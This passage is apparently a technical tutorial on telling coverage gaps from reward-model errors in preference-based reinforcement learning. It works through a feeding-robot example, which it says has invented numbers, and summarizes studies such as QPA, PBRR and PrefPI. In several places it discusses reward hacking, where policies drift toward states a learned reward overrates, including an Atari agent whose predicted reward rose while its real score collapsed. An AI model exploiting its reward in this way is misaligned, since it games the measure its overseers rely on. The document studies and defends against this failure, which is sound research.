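Without the weights, 30 errors in 100 labels would give an estimated error rate of 30%, which is too high because novel rollouts make up half the sample but only a quarter of all rollouts. If raters had labelled only novel rollouts, the estimate would be 50%, and they would have missed the errors in familiar ones. Based on the sample, about 30 of the 300 familiar rollouts and 50 of the 100 novel ones have wrong verdicts, so more than a third of the errors are in rollouts that the novelty score did not flag.

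The same estimate follows from counting how many rollouts each label represents. A familiar rollout had a 1 in 6 chance of being selected, so its label represents 6 rollouts, while a novel rollout's label represents 2. The wrong verdicts represent 5 × 6 + 25 × 2 = 80 rollouts out of 400, or 20%. This calculation works for any selection rule that gives every rollout a known chance above zero. It doesn't work for a rule that always takes the 50 most suspicious rollouts, because the others have no chance of being selected.

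Splitting the labels equally does not reduce overall precision here. A simple random sample of 100 rollouts would also have a standard error of about 4 percentage points, but it would include only about 25 novel rollouts, which would raise the standard error for that group from 7 percentage points to 10.

Raters should see the two groups in mixed order, without knowing which is which. Labels used for retraining can't give a fair measure of the new reward model's error, so it's worth holding some back. The error estimate applies only to the policy that produced the rollouts.

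### Picking rollouts for repair

To repair a coverage gap, the engineer can choose rollouts for labelling by novelty, ensemble disagreement, predicted reward or recency. Choosing by novelty also selects rollouts with harmless changes, such as a new bib, and choosing by disagreement misses any mistake that every ensemble member shares.

Choosing rollouts with high predicted reward can reveal a shared mistake such as the signed distance, because the rollouts that the reward model overrates tend to be among its highest-scoring ones. This criterion misses underestimates, such as a gentle approach from the side that raters would like but the reward model scores low.

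*End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (Avi Singh, Larry Yang and colleagues, 2019) was an early use of this idea on real robots. A classifier was first trained on example images of success. A person then periodically labelled whether a state with a high predicted chance of success really was one. Each "no" corrected the classifier on a state that the policy would otherwise have learned to seek out.

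Whatever criterion is used to rank rollouts, the top 20 may be nearly identical. Grouping similar rollouts first and taking one or two from each group avoids having raters label nearly the same rollout 20 times.

### Comparing new behaviour with old

When raters compare rollouts instead of giving pass marks, the engineer also has to choose what to compare each new rollout with. Suppose raters compare rollouts that put the spoon behind the head only to each other. They prefer $x=-0.3$ to $x=-0.5$, which corrects the direction of the reward there. But a reward of $-|x|$ in front of the face and $2-|x|$ behind the head fits all of these labels and all the frontal ones. This reward is 1.7 at $x=-0.3$ and 0 at the mouth, so the policy would still move the spoon behind the head.

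Comparisons across the two regions can determine that missing constant. The engineer can keep a set of labelled frontal rollouts as anchors and have raters compare each new rollout with some of them.

The anchors should range from poor to good. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the information one comparison gives about the difference in two rollouts' total scores is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability that the rater picks the first. This is 0.25 when the scores are equal, 0.045 when they differ by 3, and 0.0025 when they differ by 6. A new rollout that easily beats a poor anchor should therefore be compared with a better one next. With seven ranked anchors and a rater who makes no mistakes, three comparisons are enough to place a new rollout among them.

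Anchors don't guarantee a good policy. Tien and colleagues' 50 rounds of fresh labels included such comparisons, and the policy was still poor.

### When informative queries miss the policy

Labelling the rollouts that would most improve the reward model may not help the policy, a problem Hu and colleagues call query-policy misalignment. In their navigation task, random choice and ensemble disagreement often missed the current policy's states. Both methods drew clips from the replay buffer, a store of past experience that the training algorithm reuses, and much of that experience came from earlier policies. Disagreement within a reward model's ensemble may be highest for behaviour the robot no longer shows.

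The remedy is to choose clips at random from only the most recent rollouts, which in most of the tasks means the last ten. This requires only one reward model, because there is no need to measure disagreement between models.

Hu and colleagues tested this change alone by adding it to PEBBLE, a widely used preference-learning algorithm, on three simulated walking and running tasks. The clips chosen by disagreement-based selection had a low probability under the current policy. Clips chosen from recent rollouts had a much higher probability, and using them made the policy learn considerably faster from the same number of labels.

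In another test, they drew 20% or 50% of the queries from the whole buffer and the rest from recent rollouts. Performance declined on the locomotion tasks they tried. They argue that sampling from the whole buffer finds high-reward behaviour only by luck, so it wastes labels that could have helped the current policy.

Their full method, QPA, also draws half of the experience for each policy update from recent rollouts and cuts each labelled pair into many shorter pairs. The table gives mean returns, or success rates in percent for the last two tasks, with standard deviations over the final evaluations of five runs. SURF is a variant of PEBBLE that also trains on the reward model's own confident predictions.

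| Task and number of labels | PEBBLE | SURF | QPA | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker walk, 100 | 389 ± 163 | 611 ± 171 | 803 ± 133 | 949 ± 22 |
| Cheetah run, 100 | 521 ± 162 | 462 ± 168 | 653 ± 109 | 812 ± 60 |
| Quadruped run, 1,000 | 410 ± 114 | 431 ± 94 | 496 ± 139 | 660 ± 129 |
| Drawer open, 3,000 | 58 ± 41 | 47 ± 43 | 65 ± 43 | 92 ± 17 |
| Door open, 3,000 | 80 ± 40 | 50 ± 42 | 84 ± 15 | 100 ± 0 |

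QPA's gains over PEBBLE are large on some locomotion tasks and small on the two manipulation tasks, where the differences are well within the spread between runs. A program supplied these labels using the true reward. In a small check with 100 human preferences on the running task, QPA again beat PEBBLE, though the paper's authors gave those preferences.

Hu and colleagues also give an error bound that explains why labels near the current policy matter. If the reward is wrong by at most $\epsilon$ on average over the states the policy visits, and the training algorithm's value estimates (its predictions of long-run reward) add an error of at most $\alpha$, then

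$$\text{average value error}\;\le\;\frac{\epsilon}{1-\gamma}+\alpha,$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount, the factor by which each later step counts less. With $\gamma=0.99$, an average reward error of 0.02 per step can produce a value error of 2. But the bound applies to the current policy, and the next update produces a different one. This is a serious limitation for a method that deliberately labels only recent behaviour. In some tasks, QPA initially learned faster than training on the true reward, then stopped improving after the labels ended.

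There is a good case for keeping some wider queries, because recent rollouts can miss risky behaviour that the policy has yet to learn. The feeding robot may approach only from the front today, while the reward model already gives its highest scores to positions behind the head. Recent rollouts would not show this problem until the policy started to go there. The 20% test measured how fast simulated robots learned, with no extra penalty for rare dangerous behaviour, and its wider queries were drawn from old experience rather than from states chosen for their risk. A sensible compromise is to use most of the repair labels on recent rollouts, keep the random sample for measuring error, and reserve a few labels for risky behaviour that the policy might learn next.

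### Labelling in repeated rounds

If each round of labels changes the policy, the next round has to cover the new policy's mistakes. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) presents PBRR, a method that learns a correction to a human-written reward function. PBRR trains a policy on the corrected reward, and raters compare its rollouts with those of a fixed reference policy, so every label relates new behaviour to known behaviour.

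A comparison doesn't show which of the two scores is wrong. Suppose the hand-written reward is $-x$. A ten-step clip with the spoon at $-0.5$ scores +5, a clip at 0.1 scores -1, and the rater prefers the second. The correction could raise the second clip's score or lower the first's. PBRR favours lowering the first by training the correction $g$ on

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{pref}}+\lambda_1\,\underset{\text{agreed pairs}}{\text{mean}}\big[g(\tau_1)^2+g(\tau_2)^2\big]+\lambda_2\,\underset{\text{disputed pairs}}{\text{mean}}\big[g(\tau_{\text{preferred}})^2\big].$$

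The first term is the usual loss for predicting preferences. The second discourages changes to the scores of rollouts that the hand-written reward already ranks correctly. When the hand-written reward ranks a pair wrongly, the third discourages changes to the preferred rollout's score, so training corrects the ranking mainly by lowering the other rollout's score. This suits a hand-written reward that errs by scoring rollouts too high. The weights on the second and third terms shrink over the rounds so that later labels can correct other kinds of error.

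Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested PBRR on simulated pandemic policy, insulin dosing, traffic control and a small gridworld. After two updates, PBRR beat every alternative on three of the tasks and matched the best one on traffic. Several other methods oscillated, so collecting more preferences sometimes made the policy worse. One reason is that a small change in the reward can make a very different policy optimal. An engineer without access to the true reward can't easily tell which round produced the good policy, so it makes sense to keep earlier policies and have raters judge a random sample of rollouts from each.

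A baseline that repaired the same hand-written reward without a reference policy, choosing the pairs of rollouts from the current policy with the most uncertain predictions, did not find the behaviour it needed even with many labels. PBRR matched or beat the alternatives even when its reference policy was randomly initialised. However, the main results average only three runs with simulated labels, and none of the tasks involves a robot arm. In the insulin task, training for longer on the repaired reward eventually made the policy worse, so even a successful repair may hold only near the behaviour that raters have compared.

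Repeated labelling can also lead a policy to behaviour it could not produce at the start. Rho, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *PrefPI*, collect a batch of rollouts, select the most preferred ones, and train the policy to shift further in their direction. If $p$ is the current distribution of rollouts and $p^+$ the distribution of selected ones, the idealised next policy produces a rollout $\tau$ in proportion to

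$$p(\tau)\left(\frac{p^+(\tau)}{p(\tau)}\right)^{w}.$$

Suppose the top 40% of rollouts are selected each time. A kind of rollout that is always selected has a selection rate 1/0.4 = 2.5 times the average. With $w=5$, its weight grows by a factor of $2.5^5 \approx 98$ relative to a kind selected at the average rate. A rollout with zero probability stays at zero under this formula, so entirely new behaviour can arise only if the policy network generalises from the selected examples.

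On a real robot arm, three rounds of 50 rollouts raised the height at which the robot carried a cube from 10.7 to 19.8 cm. Success stayed above 90% in most rounds. In simulation, stronger steering reduced success by 20 to 30 percentage points, and success fell to about 30% in one task where the starting behaviour was very uniform. A wider range of initial behaviour helped. One simulated policy trained on transport heights from 12.5 to 17.5 cm reached about 24 cm with success above 85%, while another trained on 14 to 16 cm reached about 20 cm with success near 50%.

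PrefPI learns no reward model, which removes one source of error but also means it has no model for scoring later rollouts. Rho and colleagues compared it with methods that do learn one, and refitted those reward models on new preferences every round because models trained only on initial behaviour might become unreliable. One of these methods beat PrefPI at making an arm take a longer detour, but barely improved speed on another task. The researchers suggest that 50 labelled rollouts per round may be too few to learn an accurate reward. In the simulated height task, the preference was for a greater measured height, which is much easier to judge consistently than the comfort of a feeding motion.

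### Asking about particular features

A robot can identify which aspect of the task its human teacher left unclear, instead of choosing whole rollouts by a general score. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) does this for rewards learned from demonstrations. If a person carries a cup at very different distances from a laptop, they may not care about the distance, or they may care but have been concentrating on keeping the cup upright. The method compares how much each feature varies in the demonstrations with how much it varies under simulated policies that do or don't optimise it. The robot then names the unclear feature and asks for new demonstrations.

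In a study with 12 people and a real robot arm, demonstrations following such an explanation raised the normalised reward by 0.021 on average, while unguided demonstrations lowered it by 0.018. The explanation helped only when the learning algorithm also assumed that people had concentrated on the named feature. Without that assumption, the reward fell by 0.017. When the algorithm made the same assumption for every type of request, the differences were no longer significant. The explanations also always named the right feature, which a deployed robot could not guarantee.

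*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) replaces the new demonstrations with comparisons. The robot keeps what it learned about well-taught features, discards its estimates for the unclear ones, and assumes that irrelevant features have little weight. It then asks the question that should most reduce its remaining uncertainty. In two simulated tasks, this improved the recovered reward by an average of 13.0% over standard active learning after five questions. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four questions in one configuration.

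Another 12-person study found that both the better starting estimate and an explanation of what to look at improved the learned reward. However, when simulated people attended only to the unclear feature, performance could peak early and then decline. Their answers taught the robot how to handle that feature, but not how to balance it against the others. For the feeding robot, a rater told to "look only at the distance to the mouth" might approve a fast jab with the spoon.

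Both methods depend on a list of candidate features, so if the list leaves out food on the spoon, raters will get no questions about spills. Measuring variation can also mislead when the data covers little of a feature's range. In 98% of the feeding robot's labelled rollouts, the robot approaches from the front, so direction hardly varies. A detector that treats low variation as a sign of careful teaching could mark direction as already settled.

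### Asking about behaviour the robot has not performed

Some of the most useful movements for raters to label are ones that nobody would want the feeding robot to make near a person. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Siddharth Reddy, Anca Dragan and colleagues, 2019) proposes asking raters about synthetic behaviour instead of real behaviour. Its method, ReQueST, learns to predict how the environment responds to actions, then generates trajectories for raters to judge. It looks for trajectories with high predicted reward, low predicted reward, high disagreement or high novelty. The first two kinds can expose states that the reward model overrates or underrates before a policy reaches them.

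A search for informative trajectories can also exploit errors in the predicted physics. For example, a synthetic spoon may pass through a cheek, and labelling that image gives little information about feeding. ReQueST has to balance how informative its trajectories are against how realistic they look. Its original tests used simulated users and simple environments.

Merker and colleagues used a physics simulator for the same reason. Running arbitrary movements on a robot is unsafe, but a safety filter would leave raters with only acceptable behaviour to judge. They note that reward models fitted to filtered data tend to overrate behaviour that people would reject.

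Recordings from other tasks are another source of behaviour that needs no new robot time. In *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023), Daniel Shin, Anca Dragan and Daniel Brown chose comparisons from a fixed dataset, using measures such as ensemble disagreement, and then trained a policy on the same data. They also found that a trivial reward was enough for good performance on many existing offline learning benchmarks. Good behaviour on such a benchmark is therefore weak evidence that the raters' labels taught the reward model anything, and a constant reward is a useful baseline. A fixed dataset also can't provide clips of regions that nobody recorded.

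Engineers can also get more from each label. In Cabi and colleagues' reward sketching, raters draw a progress curve for a whole video instead of giving one judgement, which helps when only a short part of a new rollout is bad. Another approach uses unlabelled experience. In *Sample-Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (2023), Katherine Metcalf and colleagues first trained the reward model's internal features to predict what happens after each action. On several simulated locomotion tasks, their method, REED, performed as well with 50 preferences as earlier methods did with 500. Learning how the spoon moves can reduce the number of labels needed, but raters still have to indicate whether a person wants it behind their head.

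### Retraining without breaking what worked

A network retrained only on the latest batch of labels can lose distinctions it learned earlier, so training on all the labels is safer. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues restart the correction from random weights each round and train it on all the preferences collected so far. Restarting takes more compute than continuing from the old weights, but it may avoid preserving an early mistake. They did not test the restart separately.

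Combining all the labels creates the opposite risk, that the old ones drown out the new. If the engineer adds 50 new comparisons to 2,000 old ones, the new ones contribute only 2.4% of the training loss. Counting each new comparison ten times raises their share to 20%. The engineer should then check accuracy on held-out comparisons from the old region, the new region and pairs that connect the two, because an overall average could hide a loss in any of them. (Retraining can also help diagnose why the reward was wrong, if some novel rollouts stay out of the training set.)

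Retraining can also change the scale of the scores. Suppose the new reward model gives $3\hat r+2$ where the old one gave $\hat r$. Rollouts of equal length keep the same ranking, but a cut-off set on the old scale now passes different rollouts, and a fixed penalty for disagreement is a third as strong relative to the reward. Scoring the anchors with both reward models reveals the change. The engineer can then shift and rescale the new scores so that the anchors have the same mean and spread as before.

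Many training algorithms also store each reward with the experience that produced it, so after retraining, the stored rewards still come from the old reward model. PEBBLE and Hu and colleagues' method recompute all of them after every update to the reward model. This needs no raters, but without it the policy keeps learning from scores the engineer has already corrected.

Even after that, the value estimates need many updates to reflect the corrected reward. Suppose the old reward for holding the spoon at $-0.5$ was +0.5 per step. With a discount of 0.99, the estimated value of staying there is 0.5/0.01 = 50. If the corrected reward is -0.5, the correct value is -50. But the first full update only lowers the estimate to $-0.5+0.99\times50=49$, because it still uses the old estimate of future value. After $n$ full updates, the estimate is $-50+100\times0.99^n$, which stays positive until the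 69th update. The value of holding the spoon at the mouth is 0, so until then the policy would still favour holding it behind the head. An engineer who collects new rollouts too soon after retraining could therefore mistake an outdated value estimate for a failed repair.

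## Telling a coverage gap from a reward-model error

The feeding robot's reward model was wrong on 10% of familiar rollouts and 50% of novel ones. More labels will help if the novel errors come from a coverage gap, but they will mostly waste the raters' time if the camera can't see the lips. The engineer can usually find out which it is by running five checks. Some of these are established practice, in robotics or elsewhere in machine learning. None of the studies described here ran the whole sequence, so the sequence itself is an inference from the evidence. All numbers about the feeding robot are invented.

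### Step 1: Rule out failed policy training

The engineer guides the arm by hand to feed a mannequin a few times, then cuts these good rollouts and the policy's bad ones to the same length and scores them all with the reward model. If the bad rollouts score higher, policy training favoured them because the reward is wrong. If the good ones score higher, training failed to find them, and the engineer should fix it before asking for labels. With the signed-distance reward, ten steps at $x=-0.5$ score +5 and ten steps at the mouth score 0, so the reward is wrong.

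Tien and colleagues used the same check. Its result can change as labels accumulate. On HalfCheetah, with 40 labelled rollouts, the learned reward scored the failed policy above the one trained on the true reward (1,608 against 1,101). With 120 rollouts the two scores were nearly equal, and with 324 the policy trained on the true reward scored higher. The diagnosis for the same task changed from a bad reward to a failure of policy training, so the engineer should repeat the check after each large batch of labels.

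### Step 2: Measure how well raters agree

A reward model can't reliably match raters who contradict each other. To measure how often raters disagree, a second rater judges the same 50 familiar and 50 novel rollouts without seeing the first rater's verdicts.

Let $A$ be the share of rollouts on which two raters agree. If the raters are interchangeable and judge independently, the best possible accuracy against a single rater's verdicts lies in the range

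$$A\;\le\;\text{best accuracy}\;\le\;\tfrac12\big(1+\sqrt{2A-1}\big).$$

The best possible accuracy is at its lower limit when raters are unanimous on some rollouts and evenly split on the rest, and at its upper limit when every rollout is equally contentious. If the feeding robot's raters agree on 47 of 50 familiar rollouts, or 94%, the best possible accuracy is between 94% and 97%. Of the 10% error on familiar rollouts, 3 to 6 percentage points are then unavoidable for any reward model.

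Measuring agreement is standard in data labelling. The formula uses only simple probability, but it requires a good estimate of $A$, and 50 rollouts give only a rough one.

### Step 3: Compare the error on familiar and novel rollouts

The labels for this step already exist. With 50 verdicts in each group, the error rate is 10% in the familiar group (95% interval 4% to 21%) and 50% in the novel group (37% to 63%). The difference of 40 percentage points has an interval of about 24 to 56, so chance is a poor explanation for it.

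It also helps to know the reward model's error rate before the policy drifted. To estimate it, raters could pass or fail 50 old rollouts held out of training. If the reward model is wrong on 3 of them, the overall error has risen by 14 points, from 6% to 20%. Novel rollouts account for 11 of those points ($0.25\times0.44$) and familiar ones for 3 ($0.75\times0.04$).

Researchers in other areas of machine learning already break down errors like this. The method in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) attributes a rise in error to three sources:

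- more of the examples that were common in training but hard;
- a change in how features relate to outcomes;
- poor performance on examples that were rare or absent in training.

For the feeding robot, a change in how features relate to outcomes might mean that raters have become stricter. Mixing a few old rollouts into the new batch would reveal this. *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (2024) adds confidence intervals to a breakdown of this kind, but it assumes that the old and new data overlap, which is false in states no rater has labelled. It also needs images reduced to a few features first.

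A large difference between the groups doesn't prove a coverage gap, because novel rollouts may be harder to judge. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of datasets for studying distribution shift, calls measuring the drop in performance caused by such a shift "a crucial but subtle question", because the result depends on which familiar data serve as the baseline.

High error on familiar rollouts suggests a fault in the reward model, not just a coverage gap. In Tien and colleagues' feeding experiment, a reward model that could not observe the food had an EPIC distance of 0.68 from the true reward on the labelled states, compared with 0.17 for the fully informed model. The missing input caused errors on familiar states as well as new ones. Low error on familiar rollouts does not rule out a fault, however, because a missing input may matter only in the new region.

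### Step 4: Run the refit test

In the refit test, the engineer adds labels from the novel region, retrains, and checks the error on other novel rollouts. Of the 100 novel rollouts, raters have judged 50, which become the test set. They now judge the other 50 for training, along with 50 more familiar rollouts. The engineer trains the reward model from scratch on three sets of labels:

- the original labels only;
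- the original labels plus the 50 novel ones;
- the original labels plus the 50 familiar ones.

Training on the original labels alone, with several random seeds, shows how much the error changes just from retraining. The extra labels for familiar states are a control that shows whether any 50 recent labels would have helped, perhaps because raters changed their standards. If the cause is a coverage gap, labels for novel states should lower the error on those states a good deal, and labels for familiar states should hardly change it.

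The training loss needs an extra term because the original labels are comparisons and the new ones are pass/fail labels. One option is to model the chance of a pass as $1/(1+\exp(-(\hat R-c)))$, where $\hat R$ is the rollout's total score and $c$ is a cut-off fitted on the training labels. Refitting $c$ also prevents a change in the scale of the scores from looking like a change in accuracy. The new labels should carry the same weight in both enlarged sets, and that weight should be large enough to influence training alongside the old comparisons.

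The engineer should divide the novel rollouts at random but, as with novelty scores, keep each recording session on one side of the split.

The test also needs both good and bad novel rollouts. Suppose raters fail 30 and pass 20 in each half. A reward model that has learned only to fail anything unusual is wrong on 40% of these rollouts, so a useful refit must have a clearly lower error rate. If the policy produces only bad novel rollouts, this shortcut scores perfectly, and a high score shows little about whether the refit worked. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes a related problem in which a reward model's errors become hard to correct once the policy stops producing diverse alternatives.

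*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) gives the clearest argument for the familiar-label control. Young considers a hidden fact that affects labels in one region only. In the feeding example, that fact is whether the true reward is $-x$ or $-|x|$, which makes no difference in front of the face. Frontal labels, however many, do not change the uncertainty about the region behind the head, but a single error-free label from that region removes it. In a related construction, extra familiar data increases the uncertainty.

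Noisy labels take a little longer. If raters err with probability $\varepsilon$ and the two rewards are equally likely at first, the uncertainty left after $k$ novel labels is at most

$$\big(2\sqrt{\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)}\big)^k,$$

measured in nats (a bit is 0.69 nats). With an error rate of 10%, the uncertainty starts at 0.37 and is below 0.01 after ten novel labels. Fifty labels drawn from a source in which only 2% of approaches come from the side or behind would contain one such approach on average, and Young's bound says that at least 0.10 nats would remain. Real reward models choose among far more than two candidates, so they will need more labels than this.

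The refit test with its control is inferred from such arguments, and none of the reward-learning studies described here ran it in this form. Bakshi and Bose came closest by comparing two equally large sets of labels, one of which included the planner's own behaviour. They measured whether the drawer opened and how high the return was, but did not test the reward model on other rollouts from the new region.

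### Step 5: If the error stays, check whether the model can fit the new labels

If the novel error is still high after the refit, the engineer should check the error on the 50 novel labels used for training. Most networks are flexible enough to memorise 50 labels. If this one hasn't, the new labels may have had too little weight or training may have stopped too early. Training on those 50 labels alone is a quick way to rule out both. If the model still can't fit them, either its inputs look the same for good and bad rollouts or it is too simple.

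A low training error is harder to interpret, because a network whose input shows only the cheek may still memorise each verdict from the lighting or the person's jumper, then fail on other rollouts. The engineer can test the inputs directly by showing raters only what the reward model's camera recorded. If the raters agree with each other when they have a good view but can't judge the rollouts from those recordings, the reward model is missing an input.

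The next step is to change one thing at a time, such as adding a second camera, supplying the distance to the mouth as a feature, or enlarging the network. Tien and colleagues found that enlarging the network did not reliably help. In one comparison, the larger reward model was closer to the true reward on the labelled states (an EPIC distance of 0.21, against 0.23 for the smaller one) but farther from it on the states the policy reached (0.71 against 0.60).

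Better features helped more in their Itch Scratching task, where more rollouts, a larger network, perfect labels and the removal of distractors had all failed. The reward model's inputs already contained everything needed to detect a scratching motion, but the model did not learn to combine them. When the researchers added a feature that recorded each successful scratch, performance rose sharply. The engineer would miss this problem by checking only whether the inputs contained the necessary information.

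Checking training error and adding or removing inputs are ordinary practice in machine learning. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) presents a similar idea. It points out that a robot can track its uncertainty about which objective is correct without checking whether any of its candidates is correct, and it proposes measuring how well the candidates explain what the person did. Here, poor fit to the new labels serves the same purpose by suggesting that none of the candidates is correct.

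### Four possible outcomes

The table shows four results the feeding robot's engineer might get, with 95% intervals in brackets. In the first three, raters agree on 94% of rollouts in both groups.

| Verdict | Familiar error at the start | Novel error at the start | Novel error after adding 50 novel labels | Deciding evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage gap | 0.10 (0.04–0.21) | 0.50 (0.37–0.63) | 0.14 (0.07–0.26) | Adding 50 familiar labels instead leaves the novel error at 0.48 |
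| Reward-model error everywhere | 0.30 (0.19–0.44) | 0.32 (0.21–0.46) | 0.30 (0.19–0.44) | Neither set of new labels changes either error much |
| Missing input or capacity | 0.10 (0.04–0.21) | 0.50 (0.37–0.63) | 0.46 (0.33–0.60) | The error on the new training labels is still 0.40 |
| Rater ambiguity | 0.10 (0.04–0.21) | 0.50 (0.37–0.63) | Refit postponed | Raters agree on only 0.60 of novel rollouts (0.46–0.72) |

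If the problem is a coverage gap, the refit reduces the error on novel rollouts and leaves the error on familiar ones at 0.10. Because the same 50 rollouts test the reward model before and after, the engineer can count the verdicts that changed. If the refit corrected 20 and spoiled 2, the error fell by 36 percentage points, with an interval of roughly 21 to 51. The right action is to label more of the novel region, include comparisons with familiar rollouts, retrain the reward model and the policy, and then measure the error again on the new policy's rollouts. Each comparison should vary the features that the old labels left unclear. In Merker and colleagues' model, when the robot directs a person's attention to those features, a pair of trajectories that match on them gives no information.

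**Reward-model error everywhere.** If the reward model has a 30% error rate on rollouts like the hundreds already labelled, a few dozen more labels probably won't fix it. The engineer should stop training the policy on this reward and first check for a badly placed cut-off, which can produce many wrong pass marks even when the reward model ranks rollouts correctly. The next step is to read the wrong verdicts and look for a shared pattern. The difference between the error rates of 0.30 and 0.32 is uncertain by about 18 percentage points either way, so there may also be a moderate coverage gap.

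**Missing input or capacity** is also a reward-model error, but it is confined to the novel region. A reward model would get the same training error of 0.40 by marking every novel rollout as a failure, because raters passed 20 of those 50. The reward model has learned nothing that separates good side approaches from bad ones. The engineer should add a camera or a feature and repeat the refit with the labels already collected. Until that works, it is safest to keep the policy away from side approaches.

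**Rater ambiguity.** With agreement at 60%, the formula gives a best possible accuracy between 60% and 72%, so 28 to 40 points of the novel error may be unavoidable. More verdicts of the same kind would mostly add noise. The engineer should find out why raters differ. If one is judging comfort and another speed, asking about each separately, as Torne and colleagues do, should help. A panel of raters also helps if most people lean the same way. If each rater has a 72% chance of agreeing with the general opinion, the majority of five agrees with it 86% of the time. When opinion on a rollout is evenly divided, a larger panel doesn't help, and the person being fed should probably decide.

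### A failed refit may mean too few labels

Around 15 to 20 of the 100 rollouts flagged as novel probably exceeded the threshold by chance, so only about 40 of the 50 new labels cover unfamiliar behaviour. If the robot approaches from the side in half of those and from behind in the other half, the reward model has about 20 examples of each.

The test set is small too. If retraining flips ten verdicts at random, the error moves by about 6 points in a typical run, so a real improvement of less than about 12 points could easily be missed. The engineer can get 100 test verdicts in total from the same labels by repeating the test with the halves swapped, training on the 50 test rollouts and testing on the other 50.

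The engineer can also refit the reward model with 12, 25 and then 50 novel labels and compare the errors. If the error falls from 0.50 to 0.47, 0.43 and 0.38, the labels are helping, and the engineer should collect more before calling the problem a reward-model error. A flat curve and a high training error are much better evidence of a missing input.

### Why novelty and error rise together

Policy training can make reward-model error rise with novelty even when unfamiliarity does not cause the errors. As training continues, the policy moves away from the labelled states and towards states that the reward model overrates, for whatever reason. An engineer who plots error against novelty will therefore often see a rising line and conclude that unfamiliarity causes the errors, which the plot alone cannot establish.

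*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) describes an Atari experiment in which researchers froze a fully trained reward model and used it to train a new agent from scratch. The agent's predicted reward kept rising while its actual game score collapsed. Almost anything that changes steadily during such a run, including novelty, will correlate with the reward model's error.

For the feeding robot, the engineer might separate out rollouts with very high learned scores, above a level that only the best tenth of the labelled rollouts reached. Suppose the counts look like this:

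| Group | Wrong among very high scores | Wrong among the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 4 of 7 | 1 of 43 |
| Novel | 24 of 42 | 1 of 8 |

Among the high-scoring rollouts, the reward model is wrong 57% of the time in both groups. It is wrong more often in the novel group overall mainly because 42 of that group's 50 rollouts have very high scores, compared with 7 of the familiar ones. This suggests that selection by the policy matters more than novelty, but the evidence is weak because the familiar group's error rate is based on only 4 of 7 rollouts. Overestimates also raise scores, so a coverage gap could have produced the high scores.

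A better test is to generate novel rollouts that the learned reward did not select, for instance by running an early policy on a mannequin from unusual starting positions. If the reward model is inaccurate on these too, unfamiliarity is enough to cause errors. If it is accurate, the errors come from optimizing the policy against the reward model, which pushes the policy toward states that the model scores wrongly. In that case, the engineer should expect new errors after each repair.

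The refit test avoids most of this problem because the engineer randomly assigns the novel rollouts to training and testing. It shows whether labels from the region correct the errors, regardless of how the policy got there. The result applies only to the current policy.

### When the novelty score misses the feature that matters

The comparison between familiar and novel rollouts is only as good as the novelty score that divides them. Amin and colleagues give a clear example of similarity going wrong. Their method, GIFT, reuses a learned reward on objects the robot has never seen:

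1. A language model compares demonstrations a person prefers with ones they don't, and infers an intent such as "pack art supplies".
2. For each unfamiliar object, the language model decides whether it plays the same role, under that intent, as an object from training.
3. GIFT replaces the object with its training equivalent, or marks it as irrelevant, and scores the result with the unchanged reward.

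When the intent is to pack art supplies, moulding clay counts as equivalent to a paintbrush. But a broomstick and a toothbrush were closer than moulding clay to the training paintbrushes in both appearance and wording. Changing the threshold can't fix a bad measure of similarity. Even when the researchers used the correct answers to choose thresholds for these simpler measures, the measures still made many errors on objects picked to be confusing.

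In four simulated tasks with more than 50 unseen objects, GIFT predicted preferences better than either kind of similarity and better than a language model without the inferred intent. The gain over the next best method was about 20% in the two harder tasks and 7% in the others. But GIFT does not measure confidence in its predictions, and the experiments relied on text descriptions of objects that a real robot might get wrong.

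A similar failure would mislead the feeding robot's engineer. Suppose the new policy often arrives with an empty spoon, no labelled rollout has one, and the novelty score uses only joint angles. Empty spoons would then appear in both groups, and both groups would have high error. This result would match the second row of the outcomes table, but the cause would be a coverage gap that the novelty score can't detect.

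If the familiar-label control adds 50 labels from the supposedly familiar group and that group's error falls from 0.30 to 0.12, the group contained a feature the old labels had not covered. The engineer should then find that feature, add it to the novelty score and divide the rollouts again.

### When the correct score changes with the policy

Some reward models predict the chance that the robot will eventually succeed from its current state. The correct answer then depends on how good the policy is. Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, study this in language models that solve problems step by step. If $\pi_1$ is the policy that produced the labels, $\pi_2$ is the current policy, and $q^{\pi}(s)$ is the chance that policy $\pi$ succeeds from state $s$, the error of a prediction $\hat r(s)$ splits exactly into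 two parts:

$$\hat r(s)-q^{\pi_2}(s)=\underbrace{\hat r(s)-q^{\pi_1}(s)}_{\text{error for the old policy}}+\underbrace{q^{\pi_1}(s)-q^{\pi_2}(s)}_{\text{change in the correct value}}.$$

Suppose the feeding robot's early policy succeeded 40% of the time once the spoon was 0.3 in front of the mouth, and the current policy succeeds 80% of the time from the same position. A perfect prediction for the early policy is now 0.40 too low. The position has plenty of labels, so there is no coverage gap, and even a better network could not have learned the new value from the old data.

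Qiao and colleagues found that prediction errors centred on zero when they tested the model on familiar kinds of problem with the policy that had produced its labels. With a weaker policy, the predictions were too high on average, even on familiar kinds of problem. The researchers correct for this by giving more weight to ensemble members that predict lower values. That suits a weaker policy, but predictions for a robot that has improved during training are too low on average, so lowering them further would make them worse.

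This problem can look like a coverage gap in the refit test because new labels reduce the error in both cases. The control distinguishes them, since here the new policy's labels from familiar states should also reduce the error on familiar rollouts. Old labels also pull the prediction toward the old average. If 400 old outcomes from this position average 0.40 and 50 new ones average 0.80, a model trained on all of them predicts 0.44. The engineer has to discard the old outcomes or give them much less weight, whereas in an ordinary coverage gap they should stay.

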